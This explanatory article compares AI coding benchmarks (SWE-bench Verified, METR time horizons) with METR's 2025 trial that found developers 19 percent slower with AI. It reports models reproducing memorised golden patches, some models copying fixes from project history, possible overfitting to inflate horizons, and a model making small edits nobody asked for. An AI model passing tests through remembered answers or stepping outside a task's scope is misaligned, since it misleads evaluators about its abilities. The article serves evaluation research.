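# Why AI coding benchmarks looked strong while a 2025 trial found developers 19 percent slower

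## Benchmark scores and a trial that seemed to disagree

In early 2025, two ways of measuring how well AI could program gave results that were hard to reconcile. AI did well on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of automatically graded tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. The leading models of the time could resolve 40 to 52 percent of them without human help, according to *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had a "time horizon" of about an hour, meaning it had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person that long. But in a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers working on their own projects took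 19 percent longer on tasks where they could use AI tools.

The slowdown contradicted the forecasts in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR's paper on the trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). On average, the 34 economists surveyed predicted that AI would cut completion time by 39 percent, the 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38 percent, and the developers themselves expected 24 percent. The tasks did not seem out of reach for AI either, since they averaged two hours and many took about one. In the "AI-allowed" condition, developers could use AI or ignore it, so someone who found it unhelpful could work as before. On that reasoning, the worst result should have been no change.

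Some published scores were higher than METR's range, which makes the apparent disagreement with the trial more puzzling. Anthropic's product page *The best AI for developers* gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a score of 70.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Scores on the same benchmark often differ because they depend on the software around a model as well as the model.

### From an issue to a merged change

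Open-source projects keep their code in public repositories, which are shared stores of files, and outsiders may propose changes. Becker and colleagues describe how work usually begins with an issue, which records a bug to fix, a feature to build or some other job. For example, one issue came from users of pandas, a popular Python library for handling tables of data, who reported that its correlation function could return values well above 1, even though a correlation can't exceed 1.

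A contributor then changes the code. In a large, mature project, this usually means writing tests for the new behavior, updating the documentation and following the project's formatting rules, in addition to writing the few lines that fix the problem. The contributor then submits a pull request (PR), a proposal to make the change in the shared code. For the pandas bug, the pull request forced every result into the range from -1 to 1. Many projects then automatically run their full set of tests and a linter, a program that looks for formatting errors and common mistakes. Programmers call these automatic runs continuous integration.

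Another contributor then reviews the code, reading and testing it for correctness, speed and the project's style. The reviewer is often a maintainer, someone responsible for deciding which changes the project accepts, and may ask for changes. On the pandas pull request, the reviewer asked whether other functions needed a similar fix, which the issue had not raised because it was about a single function. Once the author has dealt with the comments, a maintainer merges the change and the issue closes. Some projects review every line, while others merge changes without any review.

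SWE-bench Verified grades a change at the testing stage, while developers in METR's trial recorded their working time until a pull request was fit to merge. That time included preparing the pull request and any work on it after review, but not the days spent waiting for a reviewer.

### What a unit test can check

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. METR's *Research Update* (2025), which revisits some of the trial's tasks, reproduces the tests for one of them, which was to add a function to stdlib, a JavaScript library. The function had to extract part of a text without splitting emoji and other characters that a computer stores in several parts. One test extracts the part of "hello" from position 0 to position 3, and the answer must be "hel". Another extracts the second symbol from a tulip, a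 slice of pizza and a pointing hand, and passes only if the result is the pizza. The set has 26 such checks, including some for empty text and positions counted from the end.

Benchmark designers like tests of this kind because they run quickly, need no human judge and work again on every new model. The tests are good at catching code that gives wrong answers on the listed inputs, but they don't check anything else. METR prints the human author's function next to one by an AI agent, which is a model inside software that lets it read files, run commands and work in steps. The agent's version raises an error if someone supplies a number where the text should go, a check the human's version lacks. None of the tests tries the wrong kind of input, so the results cannot reveal this difference or whether the extra lines suit the library's conventions, both of which a maintainer would see at a glance.

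The tests don't check other qualities of a change at all. METR's reviewers looked at whether the agent had written adequate tests of its own, whether the documentation met the project's standard, and whether the code was tidy and easy to maintain. Documentation is the clearest case, because it is ordinary prose that few people would trust a simple program to judge. METR uses the term "algorithmic scoring" for grading by automatic checks and "holistic scoring" for a person's judgment of the whole change. SWE-bench Verified and the tasks behind time horizons both use algorithmic scoring.

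Tests can also be too strict, so a benchmark score can be too low as well as too high. On SWE-bench Verified, according to the research institute Epoch AI, a model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. Its patch must then pass both the tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it, and those that passed all along. OpenAI warns that tests from a pull request may reject correct solutions, because their author wrote them to check one particular change, not to define what any correct solution must do. For example, if a test calls a new function by a name that the issue never mentions, a good fix that uses another name will fail.

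### What a randomized trial adds

A benchmark score measures how well a model works alone, usually with a single attempt and no feedback. It doesn't measure how the same work would go with a person in charge, which METR's trial tested. Developers listed the issues they meant to work on, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the assignment was random, the two groups of issues should be about equally hard on average. If one group takes longer by more than chance would explain, access to AI is the likely cause.

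People judge their own speed poorly, which is the main reason to want a comparison group. After the trial, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but by their own records it had made them 19 percent slower.

METR's trial measured time, whereas earlier studies of programmers at work had counted lines of code, pull requests or commits (saved sets of changes). Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise all of these counts without any more work getting done, because a developer may accept wordier code or split one pull request into several. In METR's trial the developers defined each task before the coin flip, which makes this kind of inflation much harder. In the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025), the trial's lead author, adds that a benchmark tops out when models approach a perfect score, while a measure of productivity can still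 rise from a twofold to a fivefold gain in speed.

Trials are expensive, though. METR paid its developers $150 an hour and got 246 completed tasks from 16 people. Rerunning a benchmark on the next model costs far less. A trial's result is also specific to the people, projects and tools involved.

### Converting time into speed

METR reports the change in completion time, which is the average time with AI allowed divided by the average time with AI disallowed, minus one. A result of +19% means that a job that takes 100 minutes with AI disallowed takes 119 with it allowed. Speed is the inverse of time, so the developers worked at 1/1.19, or 0.84, times their speed with AI disallowed. This is a 16 percent loss of speed, although people usually describe the result as "19 percent slower". A change of -18% means working at 1/0.82, or 1.22, times the speed with AI disallowed.

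| Change in completion time | A 100-minute task takes | Speed compared with before | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| +19% | 119 minutes | 0.84 times | METR's 2025 trial |
| -18% | 82 minutes | 1.22 times | Returning developers in METR's later trial |
| -24% | 76 minutes | 1.32 times | The developers' forecast in 2025 |
| -39% | 61 minutes | 1.64 times | The economists' forecast in 2025 |

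A percentage cut in task time and an equal percentage increase do not cancel out. Taking 50 percent less time doubles a person's speed, but taking 50 percent more reduces it only to two-thirds.

METR's wording can mislead. In its February 2026 update on the later trial, METR (2026) writes of tasks that take "19% longer" and then of "a speedup of -18%". The second figure means that the time fell by 18 percent, so the developers got faster, although a negative speedup would literally be a slowdown. Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the original paper that they use "speedup" and "slowdown" loosely, since both words refer to rates and the paper reports changes in time. In these figures, a plus sign means more time and a minus sign means less, whichever word is used.

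### Three kinds of reconciliation

There are three broad ways to make the scores and the trial fit together, and more than one could be true.

The trial may understate how much AI helps. It had only 16 developers, and METR's 95 percent confidence interval ran from +2% to +39%. Only 44 percent of the developers had previously used Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them used in the trial. METR paid them by the hour, which gave them little reason to hurry. People who rely heavily on AI may also have declined to take part because they would have had to work without it on about half of their tasks. According to the talk, Becker himself first suspected a problem with the experiment. If this explanation is right, a larger trial or one with more practiced users should find that AI saves time.

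The benchmarks may overstate what models can do. If maintainers would reject much of the code that passes the tests, a score of 50 percent does not mean half the work is done. Training could make this worse, because some of it rewards models for output that passes an automatic check. METR's 2025 update suggests that models may therefore do better on tasks that a program can grade than on tasks that need a human judge. Researchers can test this explanation by giving passing code to reviewers and measuring how much they accept.

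Both results may be right because they measure different things. A benchmark measures how often a model succeeds alone, while the trial measured whether access to a model saved time for people who already knew the code. A model with a good score does not necessarily save time. Suppose a model can solve half of a set of tasks that each take a developer an hour, and the developer tries it on every task, spending 35 minutes each time describing the problem, waiting and checking the answer. When the model fails, the developer starts again and needs the full hour. The average is 35 minutes plus half of 60, or 65 minutes per task, which is five minutes longer than working without the model, even though its 50 percent score is accurate.

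The human baselines also differ. Time horizons are based on people who have the right skills but have not worked on the task's code before. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) also timed people on a small set of METR's internal pull requests. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At that ratio, an hour's work for a contractor is between 3 and 12 minutes' work for a maintainer, who would gain little by delegating it.

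### Why the answer matters for AI research

The question matters especially to people who want to know whether AI is speeding up AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software behind AI, producing more capable systems that make further improvements. Safety research, regulation and other human institutions might not keep up. Software engineering is a large part of AI research, so evidence about programmers is directly relevant to how close such a loop is. The paper notes that most existing data comes from benchmarks, and that it is unclear how directly higher scores turn into higher productivity.

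METR's call for participants gave the feedback loop as a reason for the trial and listed relevance to AI research as a desirable feature in a project. If benchmarks overstate ability, forecasters who extrapolate from scores will expect the loop too soon. If the trial understated how much AI helps, people who rely on it could miss an acceleration that has already begun. If the two measure different things, neither can replace measurements inside the AI companies. METR's publications now include an independent assessment of AI research acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026.

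## SWE-bench Verified: fixes graded by tests

SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of how well AI models could program from August 2024, when OpenAI released it, until February 2026, when OpenAI withdrew its support. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) describes how the score spread from product launches into sales presentations and companies' plans for adopting AI. Much of the belief that AI could already do the kind of work in METR's trial rested on this score.

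### One task from issue to grade

Each task asks an agent to repeat a fix that a project has already made. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the post that launched the benchmark, prints a task from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that `kernS`, a function that turns a typed formula into an algebraic expression, crashed on an ordinary fraction:

```
text = "(2*x)/(x-1)"
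expr = kernS(text)
```

Python stopped with an error, because the code had used a variable called `kern` before giving it a value.

The agent sees this issue and the old SymPy code, but not the human fix or the tests. It has to find the function, work out why one route through the code never sets `kern`, and edit the file. It can also run the user's two lines to see the crash, then run them again after the edit to check that the crash is gone. The result is a patch, a list of lines to remove and add.

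A program then applies the patch and runs the hidden tests. For this task, the key line is:

```
assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
```

The old code crashes here, so the test fails until someone repairs the function. A patch gets no credit unless it passes this test and all the tests that SymPy already passed, which check that the patch hasn't broken something else.

The human fix is public, so whoever runs the benchmark has to keep the agent from looking it up. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the institute blocks internet access and deletes the project's history after the issue. The institute also tells the model not to change existing tests, since the grading uses the project's own. If an agent renamed a function and updated the tests to match, the original tests would still call the old name and fail.

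### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

The first SWE-bench, from 2023, drew on the same twelve projects, but many of its tasks were unfair. In one from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, the issue describes a function that ignores one of its settings. The hidden test passes only if the new code shows a warning with specific wording. Contributors had agreed on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't read.

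To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with the benchmark's original creators and hired 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3, with 3 the most severe, on whether the issue was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed any task that received a 2 or 3 from any reviewer on either question. Reviewers flagged 38.3 percent of the tasks for vague issues and 61.1 percent for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3 percent in all. From the rest, OpenAI kept as many of the longer tasks as it could and picked the others at random to reach 500.

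GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 33.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified with the best open-source agent scaffold OpenAI tried, compared with 16 percent on the original benchmark. Some of the gain came from a larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening mostly removed impossible tasks.

### Small fixes in well-known projects

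The screening also narrowed the kind of work the benchmark covers. Reviewers estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer, and *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) compared those estimates with the size of the golden patch, the human fix that the project accepted.

| Estimated time for a person | Tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 5 |
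| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | not reported |

Some fixes are smaller still. In one task from Django, a popular framework for building websites, the check on new usernames wrongly accepted names that ended in a line break. Its search pattern ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The golden patch replaced `$` in two places with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text.

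The tasks in METR's trial averaged two hours, and by these estimates only 45 of the benchmark's 500 tasks take an hour or more. But the estimates may be too low. When METR had engineers attempt four of the tasks marked as under 15 minutes, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates for all 500, and Brand and Denain note that it is unclear how well those engineers knew the projects.

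Nearly half of the 500 tasks come from Django, and the five largest projects supply more than 80 percent. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. According to an Amazon analysis that Brand and Denain cite, 87 percent of the tasks are bug fixes and only 9 percent ask for a new feature. Part of the reason is that the benchmark's creators took only merged pull requests that also changed the project's tests, which favors small, self-contained bugs.

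### Scores when the trial ran, in August 2025 and in 2026

| Date | Score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.2% | GPT-4o |
| Early 2025, when the trial began | 62.3%, or 70.2% with a custom scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| August 2025 | 74.9% | GPT-5 |
| June 2026 | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5 |

Differences in scaffold could explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores are above METR's range of 40 to 52 percent. Brand and Denain report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a score of 57.6 percent for one of its models, but the same model scored 33 percent in their own setup. Some scaffolds write several patches for each task and submit the one that looks best, which someone using a coding tool would not normally do.

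Companies have also left out tasks that did not run reliably on their computers. Epoch AI notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score covers 489 tasks and GPT-5's covers 477. If GPT-5 had failed all 23 missing tasks, its score would drop from 74.9 to about 71.5 percent. The real difference is probably much smaller, since most of the 16 tasks that Epoch AI itself leaves out have been solved by at least one model.

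The 2024 and 2025 scores are out of date as a guide to what AI can do, but they are still the right ones to compare with the trial, because its developers used models from early 2025. The newest score comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the tests the company ran before release. Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 did not include SWE-bench Verified.

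### Tests that fail right answers and pass wrong ones

By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9 percent and was rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's 2025 models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they found. The reviewers judged 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent) so faulty that even the most capable person or model would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

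In 49 of those tasks, the tests require details that the issue doesn't specify. One issue is a request for a code-diagramming tool to read Python's type hints, which are notes on what kind of value a variable holds. The project's own fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load it by that name. A correct solution that gives the function another name fails before any test runs. In another 26 tasks, the tests check for behavior that the issue doesn't mention. For example, one SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the agent is given only one of them and has to pass the tests for all three. The last seven tasks had various other faults.

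The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated the share at 5 to 10 percent. They took the 85 tasks that none of the top five systems had solved, examined 40, found 14 invalid, and applied that rate to the other 45. OpenAI's figure may be higher partly because it also examined tasks that models solved some of the time.

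Tests can also pass a fix that is wrong. A patch that made `kernS` return the right answer for the one fraction in the issue, without fixing the cause, would pass the new SymPy test. The benchmark also runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break a distant part of the project unnoticed. Brand and Denain cite work by Wang and colleagues, who ran the projects' complete test suites on AI-written patches and found that some broke other things. Neither they nor OpenAI's audit gives a rate of wrong fixes for SWE-bench Verified, so it is harder to say how much wrong fixes inflate a score than how much faulty tests lower it. METR later asked maintainers to judge patches that had passed, and they would have rejected many, though often for reasons that no test covers.

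### Answers in the training data

OpenAI's second objection was that models had already been trained on some of the answers. The twelve projects are public, and AI companies train on public code. OpenAI had warned at the benchmark's launch that this was likely, and it tested for it in 2026. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the golden patch, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns: one of OpenAI's own, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Another model judged how much each revealed. Because GPT-5 might have given the answers away, OpenAI also checked the strongest cases for leaks.

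All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. When GPT-5 prompted Gemini 3 Flash for the Django username task by its ID, Gemini returned the golden patch with correct line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced from memory the four lines that a fix to an astronomy library had removed, along with the programmer's comment above them.

A model's memory of a project can also help it pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. One of them requires a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a setting with that name in about version 4.1 and decided to include it. A programmer who had read only the issue would have had little reason to choose that name.

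This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI gives examples instead of a count, so the effect on scores is unknown. Comparing scores with the number of faulty tasks gives some idea. If the 82 were impossible to solve from the issue alone, no model could honestly score above about 84 percent. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5 percent, which leaves about 22 failures, so it passed at least 59 of the 82. Either the reviewers were too quick to call tasks impossible, or the model had information that the issue didn't contain, or both. A strong model may also guess a project's naming habits from the surrounding code.

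Faulty tests and remembered answers are probably a less serious problem for the scores that matter to the trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same kind of access to public code, but these problems matter most as scores rise from 62 to 95 percent. A model that scores 62 percent could fail all 82 faulty tasks and still have failed more than 100 sound ones.

### What replaced the benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

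OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026 by Ganhotra's dating, when it published the results of a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then examined separately. The agent review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, or 27 and 34 percent of all tasks. Most of the problems were familiar from the earlier audit, but this time OpenAI also counted tests that check too little and so let incomplete fixes pass. The agent review found this problem in 4.1 percent of all tasks, and the engineers found it in 9.4 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because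 some models copied fixes from the projects' saved history.

No single test has taken over since. Anthropic's September 2026 card still reports SWE-bench Pro, alongside newer benchmarks that address different weaknesses of the old one. DeepSWE consists of 113 longer tasks written from scratch, so that the answers can't already be in a model's training data. But Anthropic found that its hidden tests are still too narrow, often accepting only one version of the answer, so valid solutions failed. FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, uses tasks written by project maintainers and grades code quality as well as whether the tests pass. It also fails any patch that changes files outside the task, even if the change is useful. Claude Fable 5.1 lost points this way at higher effort because it sometimes made small edits that no one had asked for.

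Benchmarks can also avoid remembered answers by using private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks on software that the company licensed from real businesses, and the best system on its list solved 38.8 percent. Ten tasks are too few to show much about how AI systems perform on private code in general, and outsiders can't inspect the tasks for fairness.

### What a score of 60 percent means

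A score of 60 percent on SWE-bench Verified, roughly what Claude 3.7 Sonnet got without a custom scaffold, means that a model and its supporting software wrote patches that passed the tests on about 300 of 500 tasks. It is fair to conclude that such a system can often fix a small, clearly described bug in a popular Python project without help. This ability is useful, since users reported these bugs and maintainers thought them worth fixing.

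The figure could be too low or too high. If the model had written correct patches for all 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty and the tests had rejected every one, its true success rate would be 76 percent. Wrong patches that passed the tests and answers the model remembered would lower the rate by an amount no one has measured.

The score is also an average over mostly short tasks. A model could reach 60 percent by solving all 196 of the shortest tasks and 104 of the next group, while failing every task that reviewers expected to take over an hour. A developer with a two-hour task, like those in METR's trial, would learn almost nothing from the overall score about the odds of success. The results for the 45 longest tasks would be more useful, although the sample is small.

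The score also doesn't mean that the model would fix 60 percent of a project's issues. Reviewers removed more than two-thirds of the tasks they examined, often because the issue was too vague to work from. Maintainers routinely get vague issues and usually ask the person who reported the problem to clarify, which the benchmark doesn't allow. GPT-4o scored half as high on the unscreened set, although unfair tests account for much of the difference.

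Above all, the benchmark already has tests that separate the 300 good patches from the 200 bad ones. In ordinary work, the tests for a new fix don't exist until someone writes them, usually in the same pull request. A developer who gets a patch from the same model has to check whether it works, and the score doesn't include the time that takes.

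## Time horizons: task length as a measure of ability

An overall benchmark score doesn't show how a model's chance of success changes with task length. The time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025, comes from a curve that gives that chance for a task of any length, including the lengths in METR's trial.

### Timing people, then running models

Kwa and colleagues built the measure from 170 tasks that a program can grade, drawn from three sets. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) has 66 tasks that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. In one, the person picks which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and the right answer is `credentials.txt`. HCAST has 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take from about a minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, each counted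 as eight hours.

METR then needed to know how long each task takes a person. For HCAST, it hired professionals to do the tasks in the same computer environment as the AI agents. It recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average does. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 75. METR estimated the length of the 21 tasks that had no successful timed attempt.

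RE-Bench works differently because its problems are never complete, and solutions can only score higher or lower. METR set the pass mark for these problems at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

Each model attempted each task about eight times in a simple scaffold that let it run Python and shell commands. METR converted every result to a pass or a fail. Some tasks are closely related, such as crosswords of different sizes, so METR gave less weight to tasks from large families.

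This method measures task length by how long people take, so a one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for an hour or can run for an hour without help. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates.

### The formula and a worked prediction

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 1:

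```
p = σ(β × (log h − log t)),  where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
```

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* is the model's horizon. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios of time matter, so going from 30 minutes to an hour lowers the model's odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two.

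The formula is easier to use when written as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal (*h*/*t*) raised to the power β.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the strongest model that developers widely used in METR's trial. Kwa and colleagues put its horizon at 59 minutes for a 50 percent chance of success and at about 15 minutes for an 80 percent chance. Those chances are odds of 1 to 1 and 4 to 1, so cutting a task to a quarter of its length multiplies the odds by four, which makes β about 1. The odds are then about 60 minutes divided by the length of the task. For a task of 1.3 hours, or 78 minutes, the odds are 60/78, or 0.77, which is a 43 percent chance.

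| Task | Human time | Predicted chance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | 99.9% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 87% |
| Write a script that converts data from one format to another | 56 minutes | 52% |
| An average task in METR's trial | 2 hours | 33% |
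| Make a tool for testing stock trades about 30 times faster | 8 hours | 11% |

METR later gave the same model some of the trial's tasks, and it passed the tests 38 percent of the time, which is between the success rates predicted for tasks of 1.3 hours and two hours.

The estimated horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed little when METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which added tasks and used different software to run them. The new estimate was 60 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 32 to 106 minutes. If β stays at 1, that interval puts the model's chance of success on a two-hour task between 21 and 47 percent.

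### An hour for a newcomer

The people METR timed had about five years of experience on average, but none with the code or data used in their tasks. Maintainers have what Kwa and colleagues call context, meaning useful information that isn't in the task description. For example, a maintainer fixing a bug can guess the cause from similar past bugs, find the right file quickly, and judge whether a quick patch or a thorough repair suits the project.

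METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours.

The 5-to-18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers is the best evidence on how much context matters, but it comes from only five issues in METR's own code. Kwa and colleagues also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on these issues. The models did worse than the curve predicts from the maintainers' times, but about as well as it predicts from the contractors'. This makes sense because a model, like a contractor, starts without knowing the project.

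If the same ratio held in METR's trial, a task that takes an experienced developer two hours would take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of success would drop from 33 percent to between 9 and 3 percent. The pass rate on the trial's own tasks was much higher, at 38 percent, so the ratio from METR's five issues probably doesn't carry over to those projects. The comparison is rough because the developers' two hours also included documentation and tidying that the automatic tests don't check.

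Other choices about the human times can raise or lower the horizon. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, discusses several in a January note on the limits of time horizons, published by METR (2026). The best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's contractors, which would make the tasks shorter and the horizons lower. METR also ignored failed attempts, because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. If a failure after three hours instead counted as evidence that the task takes more than three hours, the tasks would look longer. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the independent analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) took the failures into account and got horizons 28 to 47 percent higher.

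### Too few long tasks

To measure a horizon well, METR needs many tasks of about that length, but long tasks are expensive to write and time. The original set had 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and relies on estimates for the rest.

With so few tasks, a handful of results can greatly change a strong model's horizon. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* warns that a model could raise its horizon by getting some of the longest tasks right through luck or overfitting (learning the quirks of particular tasks). About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, and Alexander Barry excluded them in an analysis that METR (2026) published in March. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, fell from almost 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference came from four RE-Bench problems that Opus 4.6 nearly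 always solved and its predecessor usually didn't. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the model is simply very good at this type of problem.

Time-horizon estimates have wide confidence intervals. For Opus 4.6, the central estimate was 12 hours and the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the central estimate literally. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals overlap even for plainly different models, such as GPT-4 and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later.

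In METR's January note, Kwa replies that the error bars should be taken literally. Opus 4.5 had a published horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa writes that the true figure could be 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the separate intervals suggest, because a set of tasks that happens to be hard for one model is usually hard for the others too. METR has also kept adding longer tasks. Those added in Time Horizon 1.1 cut the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

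This problem is much less serious for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because many of the tasks are shorter than its one-hour horizon and many are longer.

### Clean tasks that a program can grade

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have a definite right answer. Ordinary work often has none of these features. Transformer's article *Against the METR graph* lists unrealistic tasks as its first objection, and METR has never denied that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs.

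Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by scoring the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task involves a new situation, a limited resource or real-time coordination. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among tasks that take people equally long, each extra point of messiness lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percent. A typical job in a large open-source project, with a vague issue and a reviewer to satisfy, would probably score higher than METR's average, so the curve likely overstates how well models would do on it.

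The researchers' defense was that models were improving just as fast on the messier tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both the cleaner and the messier half. This is good evidence about the rate of progress, but a gap between the two halves remained, and the results don't cover tasks messier than any in the set.

Kwa raises another problem with automatic grading in METR's January note. Any task that a program can grade can also be used to train models. To avoid overestimating models, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than the AI companies' own, which Kwa considers hard.

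Task length may also be the wrong measure of ability outside METR's fields. The horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models process images poorly. Task length may not predict success even in programming. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance jobs with real prices, which should roughly follow the hours involved, but a job's price did not predict whether models succeeded. Kwa writes that the reason is still unclear. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* questions whether very different kinds of difficulty can be measured in a common unit of time at all.

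*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges METR's time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times as long as Google's. However, METR had not measured these horizons directly, so Naam inferred them from the models' results on other benchmarks. That inference may explain some of the gap, but attributing a 33-fold difference to it alone would require strong evidence.

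### Why half the time?

METR chose a 50 percent success threshold partly because it is the easiest level to measure. Near 50 percent, a modest number of tasks is enough to show the length at which a model's success rate crosses the threshold. The threshold can still look too generous, since few people would hand work to a colleague who fails half the time. But according to Kwa's note, measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost all of them free of errors. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, no model could score 99 percent, and every model's 99 percent horizon would come out as zero.

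METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, which in the original paper are on average about a fifth as long as the 50 percent horizons. They add less information than they seem to because the fitted curve has only two parameters. A model that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore get a lower 80 percent horizon, even if it does just as well on easy ones.

A 50 percent horizon also doesn't show how success varies from task to task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Developers could save time on every task they delegated by giving the model only the first group, but they have to check all of its work if they can't identify that group in advance.

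Kwa accepts that people can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than a model's horizon. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, especially when mistakes are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either, because the remaining failures are often more complicated and take longer to fix. To estimate a speedup from a horizon, researchers would have to measure the time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves. METR's trial measured the total of these times, none of which the horizon includes.

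### How much the curve itself matters

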